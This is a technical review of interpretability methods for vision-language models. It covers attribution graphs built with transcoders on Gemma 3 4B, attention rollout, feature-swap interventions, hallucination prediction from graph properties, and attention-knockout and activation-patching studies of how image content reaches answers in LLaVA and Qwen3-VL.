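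In the example, the "otter" feature has an influence of 4/6, or 0.67, on the word. "Wet fur" supplies two thirds of the absolute input to that feature and has no direct effect on the word, so its influence is 0.44. The influences of the three nodes without inputs, which are image token 1 (0.58), image token 2 (0.22) and the error node (0.19), add up to 1, apart from rounding.

Ameisen and colleagues call the share of influence that starts from input tokens the replacement score, which is 0.81 here. In one of their graphs for a text prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, so most of the influence in the per-layer graph came from error nodes. That is only one prompt in a different model, but it is a reason to check the score when a graph of a VLM looks clean. A low FVU at each layer doesn't guarantee a high replacement score, because a path through many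 layers can pick up error at each one.

Yang and colleagues keep the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence and the edges that account for 98% of what remains, the same thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features, which is too many to read as an explanation, so people label them and merge those that seem to have the same function. The edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members. Yang and colleagues call the simplified graph a circuit.

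Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features by clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged these features because only the initial D mattered for the acronym the model was completing. The differences might have mattered on another prompt. Two careful people could draw different circuits from the same graph. Adding signed edges can also hide an effect, since edges of +3 and −3 between the same two groups sum to zero and appear as no connection.

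### What changes with an image

Yang and colleagues extended *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes these graphs for text models. The formulas stay the same. The 256 image tokens are source nodes, like word embeddings, and an edge from an image token uses the token's whole vector in place of a feature's activation and decoder vector.

The graph therefore starts at the projector's output. It can show that image token 40 activated a feature for fur, but not how SigLIP's 27 layers encoded the fur in that token. If the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand, for example, the graph can't directly show whether the encoder lost the information about the sixth finger.

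Image tokens may also dominate the graph if their vectors have norms as large as in the models that Krojer and colleagues trained. Strong edges might then run directly from image tokens to late features, with the features in between contributing little.

In a text-only graph, a feature can receive edges only from its own position and earlier ones. Gemma's image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so a feature at the first image token can receive edges from all 256 image tokens. The example's edge from image token 2 to "wet fur" depends on this, and a purely causal graph would have omitted it. Two-way attention roughly doubles the number of connected pairs among the image tokens, from 32,896 to 65,536.

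### Which part of the picture a token reflects

Labelling a feature from the inputs that activate it most is easy on text, because researchers can read the word. If a feature is active on image token 137, they need to know what that token reflects. Damianos and colleagues use the token's place in the grid. But SigLIP has already mixed information across the picture, so Yang and colleagues use attention rollout, which estimates how much each position at the end of the encoder drew on the others. For each of the encoder's last K layers, they

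1. select the attention heads whose attention is most concentrated and average their attention matrices;
2. add the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, and rescale each row to sum to 1.

Multiplying the resulting matrices gives the rollout:

R = Ã(L) · Ã(L−1) · … · Ã(L−K+1)

where L is the last layer. (The paper prints the factors in the opposite order, which doesn't fit its own description of each row as one position's attention.) They then average neighbouring positions and enlarge the result into a heat map over the picture.

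Suppose there are only two positions. Position 1 gives 0.8 of its attention to itself and 0.2 to position 2, while position 2 gives 0.4 to position 1 and 0.6 to itself. Adding the identity matrix and rescaling gives the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Over two such layers, position 1 draws 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 from itself and 0.17 from position 2.

The rollout tracks where attention went and how strongly, but not what the heads copied. It also leaves out the MLP blocks, the less concentrated heads and all layers before the last K. Yang and colleagues report that the maps sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region. A bad map does not affect the graph's edges, because the rollout is not used to calculate them, but it can lead people to mislabel a feature and so misread the circuit.

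The choice of example pictures matters for the same reason. Besides 28,000 general images, Yang and colleagues use 20 to 100 pictures from the internet that relate to the one they are tracing. They write that thirty photographs of sea otters made the features in their otter graph much easier to interpret. But every picture in such a set that strongly activates a feature will show an otter, even if the feature responds to wet fur or to anything floating on its back. The small set can make a label more precise only if the feature is also inactive on most of the general images.

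### Training transcoders on images as well as text

A transcoder trained without image tokens might reconstruct them badly, and the graph would then consist largely of error nodes at the image positions. Yang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. At 256 tokens per picture, image tokens make up only about 15% of this mixture. Damianos and colleagues trained theirs first on 200 million tokens of text, then on 300 million tokens of mixed data.

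For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained transcoders on the text passages alone. The multimodal transcoders had a lower FVU at every layer, and the gap was widest in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 34. They conclude that visual information joins a unified representation in these layers, so explaining them requires both modalities.

The evidence for this is weak because each transcoder was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison varies both the transcoder and the data. If image tokens are simply easier to reconstruct, the transcoder trained on the mixture will score better even if it reconstructs text no better. Suppose the FVU is 0.20 on text and 0.05 on image tokens. With equal variance, adding 15% image tokens lowers the overall FVU to about 0.18. The wide gap at layer 15 could then mean that image tokens are especially predictable there. Testing both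 transcoders on the same image tokens, and separately on the same text, would show whether the transcoder or the data explains the difference.

They also single out layer 11, whose transcoder is harder to interpret, and attribute this to the layer being one of five in Gemma with attention over the whole context. If that explanation is right, the transcoders for the other four should also be harder to interpret.

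### Reading layers off a graph

Every feature in the graph has a layer and a position, so researchers can look for the first layer at which image-driven features feed concept features, which respond to both pictures and text about the same thing. They follow the strong edges up from the image tokens to the first concept feature that gets most of its input from visual features. Yang and colleagues find features that combine visual and semantic content only from around layer 20. The layer found this way depends on how the features are labelled, and it can be too late if the transcoders split a concept into separate features for images and text, as SAEs do.

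The graph shows only roughly where image content moves to text positions. An edge from an image position at layer 5 to a text position at layer 20 shows that content moved between them, but J sums all the routes connecting the two, so attention could have moved it in any of 15 layers. Researchers would have to split the edge by attention head to find the layer.

Damianos and colleagues tested whether the method draws paths from an image even when it is irrelevant to the question. They paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. The graphs showed hardly any connection from the image tokens to the answer, and zeroing the highest-ranked patches barely changed the answer's probability. This is an easy test because nothing in the photographs is relevant to the sum. A harder test would use a question about the dog in a picture that also contains a cat, and check that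 the paths avoid the cat.

Even a strong edge is a hypothesis about the original model, because transcoders may reproduce an MLP block's output by a different mechanism. Researchers test it by changing a feature and observing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues note that a single edge is almost certain to pass this test when attention is frozen, because the edge follows from the same fixed weights. It is more informative to check whether the change propagates through later features as the graph predicts. Across 20 text prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it. They made these changes in the original model, whereas Yang and colleagues made theirs in the replacement model, so a mechanism that exists only in the transcoders could have passed their test.

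### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph shows what information each attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but this edge explains almost nothing about how the model found the word. The model matched the two occurrences of "Aunt", and that match affects only the attention weights.

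The graph does not show how attention is directed, which is often the main part of answering a question about an image, because the text positions have to select the relevant image tokens. When someone asks for the colour of the car on the left, the graph may show a path from a feature for red paint to the word "red", but it will not show how the word "left" directed attention to the red car instead of the blue one beside it.

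In the small example, the text token gave half its attention to image token 1. If a different question lowered that share from 0.5 to 0.1, the edge from "wet fur" to the "otter" feature would drop from 2 to 0.4, even though "wet fur" was as active as before. The graph would have no edge connecting the question to this drop.

An attention weight depends on the states of both the attending token and the token it attends to. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suggest attributing it to pairs of features, one from each token, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) still freeze the attention patterns in *CLT-Forge*, a newer open-source library for building these graphs, and list attention attribution as an important next step.

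## What attribution graphs have shown

Yang and colleagues presented their graphs of Gemma 3 4B in June 2026 as a Findings poster at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The paper describes circuits for four pictures: a sea otter, the planet Mars, an unfinished sum and a hand with six fingers. The table lists the main findings, with the layers and interventions reported for each.

| Finding | Layers | Intervention |
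|---|---|---|
| A sea otter activates features for similar animals | Upper | None |
| Visual features for Mars lead to the answer "Mars" | Middle | Mars features suppressed, Earth features inserted |
| A picture of Mars activates features for space shuttles | Lower middle | None |
| A pictured sum activates features for digits and operations | Lower to upper middle | None |
| A six-fingered hand activates features for the number five | Given only for a side branch (upper) | None |

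In the abstract, Yang and colleagues write that steering and patching prove that the circuits are causal. This claim can apply only to the Mars circuit. The main text refers readers to the appendix for detailed intervention experiments, but the appendix describes the four circuits without reporting any further interventions.

Human experts labelled and grouped the features in every circuit. Yang and colleagues don't report whether other experts would have drawn the same circuits, or how many pictures they traced before choosing these four. They acknowledge that the amount of manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

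### Swapping Mars for Earth

The prompt was "This is the planet", shown with a picture of either Mars or Earth. In the appendix's graph for Mars, a general planet feature feeds more specific features, which lead to a feature that combines the word "Mars" with the planet's appearance. This feature contributes most to the answer.

To change a feature at one position, Yang and colleagues update the residual stream h there:

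h ← h + (v − z) d

In this formula, z is the feature's current activation, v is the new value and d is the feature's decoder vector. Suppose a feature for reddish discs has activation 5 on an image token, while a feature for blue oceans has activation 0 there but 4 in the Earth run. The swap sets the first feature to 0 and the second to 4, so it adds −5 times the first decoder vector and 4 times the second. The rest of the residual stream is unchanged, so later layers still receive the original Mars token from the projector, together with the edit.

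Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated the visual features from the Earth graph. The features in later layers and the answer then became Earth-related. This is the best evidence in the paper because the change spread through several layers as the graph predicts.

However, Earth is an unfortunate choice of replacement, because the model may well complete "This is the planet" with "Earth" even without any information about the picture. Suppressing the Mars features alone could therefore have produced the new answer and made later features Earth-related too. Yang and colleagues don't report what happened when they only suppressed the Mars features. Inserting features from a picture of Saturn would be a stronger test, since the model is unlikely to answer "Saturn" by default.

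The paper also doesn't specify how many features they changed, or how strongly. This matters because large edits can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with what the features mean. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026), setting less than 0.5% of an SAE's features to zero changed 57% of a VLM's predictions. But steering with all task-related features at once pushed the residual stream away from its usual states and made the output drift. Such damage would not usually produce a sensible answer like "Earth", but a default answer might survive it.

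Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions in the replacement model. The error nodes correct the graph but not these runs, and the paper doesn't report how often the replacement model agrees with Gemma. On text, Ameisen and colleagues found that a replacement model agreed with the original model on only about half of their prompts.

Image patches may be even harder for transcoders to handle. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests transcoders in ViT-B/32, a vision encoder. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders in the last few layers hardly affected the results, but replacing them in all layers and for all tokens made the results worse. Gemma's language model may behave differently, since its image tokens have already passed through an encoder.

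The replacement model presumably still answered "Mars" before the swap, so it can't have drifted too far from Gemma on this picture. But the inserted features might affect later transcoders differently than they would affect the real MLP blocks. An easy check would be to add the same vectors to the residual stream of the unmodified Gemma.

### Otters and space shuttles

Gemma writes "sea otter" as two tokens, so Yang and colleagues needed two graphs, one for "sea" and one for "otter" with "sea" already in the prompt. The model gave "sea" a probability of more than 90%. In both graphs, the picture strongly activated a feature for sea lions. Yang and colleagues also found that sea otters, seals and beavers activate the same features in high layers, which they take as a sign that the language model has its own visual space, in which animals that look alike are close together.

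Sea lions and sea otters also have more in common than their looks. Both are marine mammals, and both names begin with "sea". Beavers are a better example because they live in fresh water, but a text about beavers would still share many words with one about otters, such as "fur" and "swimming". Things that look alike but have little else in common would make a better test. If a feature were active on pictures of oranges and basketballs but not on text about either, it would be hard to explain by meaning.

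Another feature in the otter graph seems instead to group pictures by name. It is active on pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look nothing like otters but have "sea" in their names. It may even make the model write "sea". Tarng and colleagues distinguish features of that kind from features that respond to a concept.

Yang and colleagues also found a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. If the label is right, the picture activated knowledge about the animal that it doesn't show. Nobody tested the effect of removing the feature, so it is unknown whether this knowledge helped the model name the otter.

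In the Mars graph, features for planets activate features for rockets and space shuttles in what Yang and colleagues call the mid-lower layers, although the picture contains no rockets or shuttles. They describe this as a visual association that is independent of semantics. But planets don't look like shuttles, and the two appear together in pictures and writing about space, so the association is at least as likely to reflect their shared subject.

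The label could also be too narrow. A feature that responds to anything photographed against a black sky would be active on an image of Mars, and its strongest examples might happen to be shuttles. It would help to test the feature on a photograph of a shuttle on a runway in daylight and on a text about shuttles without any picture. If the text activated the feature, images and text would share it in the lower half of the network, well before layer 20, where Yang and colleagues place the first shared features.

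### Adding digits and counting fingers

To study arithmetic, Yang and colleagues used a picture of an unfinished sum, such as 1 + 2. In the lower layers, the image tokens activated features for numerals, including one for numbers between 0 and 5. Intermediate layers contained visual features for the result, "3", which were also active in other contexts. Higher layers contained features for mathematical operations.

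Other number features have little to do with written sums. One is active mainly on charts, apparently near the 3 on an axis, and others are active on groups of three objects. So the language model receives at least some information about small quantities from the vision encoder.

The paper gives two accounts of where the addition happens. In the main text, Yang and colleagues suggest that the model computes partly within visual space. In the appendix, they hypothesize that the operation features add the numbers in semantic space, the same way as for text. The model could do both, but the graph can't show whether it does because, as they note, it is difficult to distinguish features that carry out a computation from features that represent its result. If the "3" feature only represents a result computed elsewhere, its visual character doesn't show how the model added the numbers.

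Exact layer numbers would help here, because "intermediate" and "middle-upper" are too vague to establish the order of the features. Features can affect only later layers, so the operation features can't have produced the "3" feature if it comes before them.

The sum 1 + 2 is also a poor choice if it is typical of the sums tested, because a model could get 3 by continuing the counting sequence, without adding. A good test would be to use the Mars procedure to replace the features for the 2 with those for a pictured 4, and see whether the answer changes to 5.

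The model got the six-fingered hand wrong, completing "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5. It scored 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph shows a path from the image tokens to the answer through features for the number five. An important feature on this path represents the look of a hand together with the number five. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sight of a hand activates "five" directly, without robust counting.

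This is plausible, but the word "fingers" in the prompt could by itself make "5" likely. Tracing the same prompt with a picture of an empty wall would show how much of the answer depends on the hand. The upper layers also contained features for the number two, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to hands coming in pairs.

The main text and the appendix differ on the cause. According to the main text, strong hand features suppress the visual features for "6" to the level of unrelated numbers. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues report finding no feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph. A low score for the token "6" isn't evidence that the model suppressed a feature for it.

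Because they found features for groups of three elsewhere, they suspect that the vision encoder failed to pass on the sixth finger. The missing feature for six is weak evidence for this, because pruning removes features with little influence on the answer and so would remove a feature for six that the model didn't use. The transcoders may also lack a feature for six objects, in which case the information would end up in the error nodes.

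A linear probe on the 256 image tokens could test the encoder directly. If the probe could distinguish six-fingered hands from ordinary ones, the information reached the language model and the error arose later. If suppressing the feature that combines a hand with "five" then made "6" the most likely answer, the model had represented the count, but the familiar number had overridden it.

### Layer 15, layer 20 or the final layers?

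Yang and colleagues make three statements about where images and text come together in Gemma's 34 layers.

| Statement | Relative depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual information joins unified representations around layer 15 | 0.44 | Multimodal training lowers the FVU most here |
| Features combine visual and semantic content from around layer 20 | 0.59 | Labels that people gave to features |
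| The visual and semantic streams merge in the final layers | Close to 1 | Visual features that persist into high layers |

The second and third statements could describe the beginning and end of one gradual process, in which joint features first appear around layer 20 and purely visual features continue alongside them until near the output. The two statements are consistent if "merge" means that the last purely visual features disappear.

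The first statement doesn't fit this process. Yang and colleagues tested each transcoder only on its own kind of data. Even in a fair comparison on the same image tokens, if a text-trained transcoder did worst at layer 15, that would suggest that images and text differ most at that layer, not that they join there. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in higher layers to the representations becoming more uniform, so a large gap should mean that they are less uniform.

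The evidence for layer 20 is more relevant, but it depends on how well the transcoders work in earlier layers. Many of their features there are "dead", meaning almost never active over a long stretch of training, and the share is much higher at layer 3 than at layer 15. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no mature method for extracting low-level features, such as patterns and colours, from the lower layers. The lack of joint features before layer 20 might therefore be partly due to a lack of good features. Their arithmetic circuit is a possible exception. Based on its numeral features, they suggest that images and text may converge in lower layers when the content is simple.

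People also have to decide whether a feature counts as joint. They look at the inputs that activate it most, and if these are all pictures, the feature appears purely visual even if text activates it too, though less strongly. The modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues applied to embeddings would avoid this problem. Computing it for every feature at every layer would show how the sharing of features between images and text changes with depth, without relying on a handful of labelled graphs.

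The merging in the final layers is partly a product of the method. All paths in an attribution graph lead to the output words, so paths from the picture and the prompt have to meet somewhere before the end. The persistence of visual features in high layers is better evidence, since the method doesn't require it. But the main example is the features that sea otters, seals and beavers share, and these might not be purely visual.

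It would also help to know which tokens the joint features are active on. A joint feature on an image token is evidence that the token has come to resemble text, while one on the last word of the prompt shows that attention has already moved image content there. The joint Mars feature contributes most to the answer, so it may well be on the last word. In that case, layer 20 has more to do with moving image content into the prompt than with image tokens coming to resemble text.

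### A second study of the same model

Damianos and colleagues also worked with Gemma 3 4B but trained their own transcoders, which had 40,960 features per layer, about a quarter as many as Yang and colleagues used. Because both groups traced the same model, agreement between them wouldn't show that the results hold for other VLMs. Kravets and colleagues used SAEs and found that image tokens came to resemble text in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA. Yang and colleagues also suspect that Gemma's vision encoder and two-way attention between image tokens complicate their graphs.

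Damianos and colleagues wanted to know whether transcoders are better than SAEs at finding the parts of a picture that affect a word. They applied both to the outputs of the MLP blocks while the model captioned photographs from Flickr30K, and concentrated on nouns and adjectives. For a target word with score y, they calculated an importance score for each image patch:

S = Σ f_i (d_i · g)

The sum runs over all features and layers. Here f_i is a feature's activation at the patch, d_i is its decoder vector, and g is the gradient of y with respect to the MLP output, which measures how much a small change in that output would affect the word's score.

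They then zeroed the 1, 5 or 10 patches with the highest scores and measured the word's probability and the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. In their examples, zeroing the patches the transcoders identified lowered the probability and raised the entropy more than zeroing those the SAEs identified. They conclude that transcoders give stronger and more stable results.

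The appendix adds more example pictures, but neither it nor the main text gives averages over the dataset, so it is unclear how large the difference usually is or how often the SAEs do better. There is also no comparison with randomly chosen patches.

The formula also allows little real difference between the methods. Suppose the MLP output at a patch is (4, 2) and the gradient is (1, 0.5). An SAE might rebuild the output as (4, 0) + (0, 2), and a transcoder as (3, 3) + (1, −1). The SAE features then contribute 4 and 1, and the transcoder features contribute 4.5 and 0.5, but the total is 5 for both.

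In general, summing the contributions of all features gives the reconstructed MLP output, minus the bias, multiplied by the gradient. Both methods reconstruct the same MLP output about equally well. If Damianos and colleagues summed the contributions as the formula indicates, any difference between the patches must come from the biases and reconstruction errors, so it can't show that transcoders give a better account of the computation. Using the original MLP output in the formula, without any dictionary, would be a useful baseline.

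In the control with questions that can be answered without the picture, removing the highest-ranked patches made hardly any difference, but removing ten random patches should make no difference either. The graphs from this control are more informative because they could have shown strong paths from the image to the answer but didn't.

### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

Damianos and colleagues then tested whether graphs look different when the model hallucinates. They took 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark for hallucinations about images. GPT-5 labelled 50 answers as correct and 100 as hallucinated. They calculated five properties of each answer's graph.

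| Property | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers spanned | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Distance between tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 0.050 | 0.053 |

The last three differences are statistically significant at p < 0.01, but they are small. A logistic regression on all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68 in five-fold cross-validation, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on hallucinated and correct answers, was 0.60.

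A random classifier should average 0.50 on both measures, but the one Damianos and colleagues used for comparison scored 0.55, which gives an idea of how noisy the results are with 150 answers. With only 50 correct answers, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.04, so there is probably some signal. It is far too weak to detect hallucinations reliably, and Damianos and colleagues don't claim that it competes with detectors that use the model's output.

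If hallucinated answers are shorter on average, the classifier may be detecting their length rather than the model's reasoning. The distance between tokens influences the classifier most, and that distance probably depends on answer length, since later words are further from the image. Damianos and colleagues point out that the classifier has no access to the generated text, but the distance may reveal the length anyway. Comparing it with a classifier based only on length would show how much the graph adds.

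The first two rows of the table also show that an average path covers 32 of the 34 layers but has only about three nodes, so there is roughly one feature between its start and end. Unless the tracing procedure keeps the number of nodes low, most image content reaches the answer in a few long jumps through the residual stream and attention. That differs from the gradual progression from "planet" to "Mars" that Yang and colleagues describe, although some paths may have more nodes than the average.

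Damianos and colleagues also checked whether their features are monosemantic, meaning that each represents a single concept. Across 10,000 samples from Flickr30K, only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for just one of 2,413 distinct text tokens. About half were active for between 21 and 100 tokens, and 45 were active for all 2,413. They conclude that the features aren't monosemantic.

This test is too strict in one respect, because a feature that is active for 30 of 2,413 tokens could still represent a single concept. A good feature for dogs should be active on "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "terrier", and perhaps on "leash" when the leash is attached to a dog. The 45 features that are active for every token are more of a problem, because they can appear in any graph without revealing anything about the picture. Yang and colleagues describe their own features as monosemantic, but they don't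 report a comparable test.

### Graphs of an image generator

Researchers have tested attribution graphs more thoroughly on a model that produces images. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced FLUX.1 schnell, which turns noise into a picture in four steps. In the model's first 19 blocks, text and image positions have separate weights and exchange information only through joint attention. Across 20 image features, the share of attribution that came from text positions fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. Suppressing text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps never did. Human annotators compared the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. Only the MLP block containing an edited feature ran as a transcoder. Mazur and colleagues also suppressed sets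 of four features to correct colours that the model tends to get wrong, as when it is asked for a white stop sign. When three of the four were chosen from the graph, the colour was right in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.7% when the three were features often active together with the fourth. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%). The shift from text to image and the advantage in correcting colours also appeared in two other image generators, though the shift was weaker in one of them. These results don't show where a VLM reads a picture, since the content flows from text to image. Mazur and colleagues did, however, run the kind of control that is missing for Mars. When they suppressed the features for a dog without adding anything, a cat appeared in only 1 of 36 pictures.

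## Blocking attention and swapping activations to follow image content to the answer

An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can't show what a model would answer if some tokens couldn't attend to others. Attention knockouts test this, and activation patching shows which positions carry the content that decides the answer. Some patches change single features, such as swapping Mars for Earth in Gemma, and others move whole sub-circuits between the text and image versions of a task. Most studies of the route from image to answer work with larger units, dividing the prompt into image tokens, question tokens and the last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.

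Image content can reach the last token by two paths. On the direct path, the last token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated path, the question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the last token then attends to the question tokens.

### Measuring a knockout and a patch

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, adds a mask, and applies the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. A mask value of 0 leaves a connection open, and −∞ closes it. A knockout closes extra connections:

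M_ij = −∞ if i ∈ T and j ∈ S

Positions in T are blocked from attending to positions in S. Choosing the last token as T and the image tokens as S blocks the direct path.

Suppose the last token gives 0.2 of its attention to the image, 0.5 to the question and 0.3 to itself. When we block attention to the image, the softmax rescales the remaining 0.8 to 1, so the question gets 0.625 and the last token gets 0.375. The knockout closes the direct path from the image, but it also increases the last token's attention to the question by 25%.

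To measure a patch, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, use an original input x and a counterfactual input x̃ with the same question but a different picture and answer. They calculate how far patching one group of tokens from the counterfactual run raises the probability of the counterfactual answer ỹ:

restoration score = (P_patched(ỹ) − P(ỹ | x)) / (P(ỹ | x̃) − P(ỹ | x))

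If x shows a circle and x̃ a star, the model might give "star" a probability of 0.02 on the circle and 0.92 on the star. If the patch raises the first probability to 0.47, the score is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1, so a patch that makes "star" less likely gets the same score as one that does nothing.

A knockout tests whether the model can answer without a path. If it still can, it must have another way to reach the answer, but it may normally use the blocked path. A patch leaves all the connections open, so it is better evidence of what the model normally does.

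### Through the question, or straight to the last token?

Two studies of LLaVA reached different conclusions about the path image content takes to the answer. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, with about 920 questions per type. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly, blocked one attention connection at a time in a window of nine layers, and moved the window through the network. They measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%.

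In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average when the window was at layers 0 to 4. A second drop, of about 21%, appeared around layer 10 for four of the six question types. Blocking attention from the last token to the question also lowered the probability, mostly in the middle layers, where it fell by up to about 30%. Blocking attention from the last token to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

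Zhang and colleagues also used human-drawn boxes around objects to separate image tokens inside the objects in the question from those outside them. Blocking the tokens outside caused most of the early drop, and blocking those inside caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information about the whole picture and then about the relevant objects.

The evidence for the later stage is stronger. The rest of a picture usually covers more tokens than the objects in question, so blocking it removes more connections and disturbs attention more. That could explain part of the early drop, but not why blocking the smaller set of object tokens causes a larger drop around layer 10.

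Neo, Ong and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025. They first looked for the image tokens that carry information about an object in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They selected 4,318 COCO photographs in which a target object covered about 2% to 4% of the image, then kept only those where the model stopped naming the object once noise covered it. They then replaced some of the 576 image tokens with an average image token. When they replaced the tokens on the object and their immediate neighbours, 33 on average, the model's descriptions no longer identified 72% of the objects it had previously identified correctly. When the model was asked specific questions about 100 pictures, such as "What is on the bed?", the loss was 87%.

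Neo and colleagues then blocked attention and found that the last token extracts the object's identity from these image tokens in the middle to late layers. So they found a direct path for naming an object, whereas Zhang and colleagues found almost none.

In *What's in the Image?* (2024), Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel had LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 describe images, but stopped the generated words from attending to the image, so visual information could reach the description only through the prompt's text. According to Salazar and colleagues' summary, the text tokens hold information about the whole picture that enables the model to describe it.

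The choice of model can't easily explain the disagreement, because all three studies included LLaVA-1.5, but their tasks differed. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object. Zhang and colleagues asked it to choose between attributes, compare objects or work out where one object was relative to another. Three of their six question types listed the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?"

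### Making the image and the text disagree

Salazar and colleagues tested whether the path from image to answer depends on the task. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on three tasks: recognizing an object, locating it in the picture (localization), and locating it relative to another object (relations).

The synthetic pictures show coloured shapes on a white background, placed on a three-by-three grid. The two pictures in a pair differ only in what the question asks about. For recognition questions, a circle might become a star of the same colour in the same place. For localization questions, the shape moves, and for relation questions, it moves around a second shape in the centre.

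With photographs, they made pairs for localization and relations by flipping the picture horizontally, which turns "left" into "right." For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that fit the same question, most often "What is the person holding?" They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both images.

The main experiment patched all the question tokens at every layer. The image tokens then represented one picture, such as a circle, while the question tokens carried any information they had received from a second picture, such as a star. The table shows how often the answer matched the second picture in three sizes of Qwen3-VL. All other answers matched the first.

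| Task | Pictures | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Relations | Photographs | 91.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 89.9% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

In the 4B model, 100% of the synthetic recognition answers followed the image, and 98% of the synthetic relation answers followed the text. So Neo and colleagues could be right about recognition, and Zhang and colleagues could be right about relations.

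Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. For recognition, patching the image tokens changed the answer throughout the network, while patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, patching the image tokens changed the answer in early layers. The content moved to the question tokens in intermediate layers, and after that, patching the image tokens had no effect.

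InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, though the patches were somewhat less effective. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, localization was text-mediated even on synthetic pictures. The results for the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL come only from patching all layers at once, so they don't show whether content moves at the same relative depth in larger models. The tests of recognition in photographs used only 56 to 73 pairs per model.

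Localization switched from the direct to the text-mediated path when photographs replaced synthetic pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a model has to find the right object among distractors in a photograph before it can output the object's position. This makes sense, because the synthetic pictures show a single shape on white, with no distractors. However, the photograph pairs tested only left and right, while the synthetic pairs also included top and bottom. Adding distractors to the synthetic pictures would show whether distractors cause the switch.

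For recognition, the prompt's format mattered too. When the prompt asked for a single word, the direct path dominated. When it listed the possible answers, patching the question tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer. Rewording the question had no such effect.

One possible reason is that when the prompt lists the options, the word "star" can attend to the image and record that it matches, so the last token only has to find the matching option. If so, the answer options in half of the question types that Zhang and colleagues used may have increased the text-mediated flow they observed.

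### When a blocked path has a substitute

The question tokens contained the answer, even though they didn't affect open recognition in the paired test. Salazar and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run on the real picture. The model then recognized every synthetic shape and 82% of the objects in photographs (92% when a plain black or white image replaced the noise). It also correctly answered at least 95% of the relation and localization questions, including all of those about synthetic pictures.

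Synthetic localization got a restoration score of only 0.08 despite this perfect accuracy. Salazar and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", but the model's actual first choice was "center" for 399 of the 400 pictures with the intervention and for 184 without it. So the question tokens contained the direction, but the model wouldn't usually have given it as the answer.

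They also closed one path at a time in all layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for selected cases.

| Model and task | Image to last token | Image to question | Question to last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, synthetic recognition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, synthetic relations | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, relations in photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
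| Qwen3-VL-4B, localization in photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, synthetic recognition | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |

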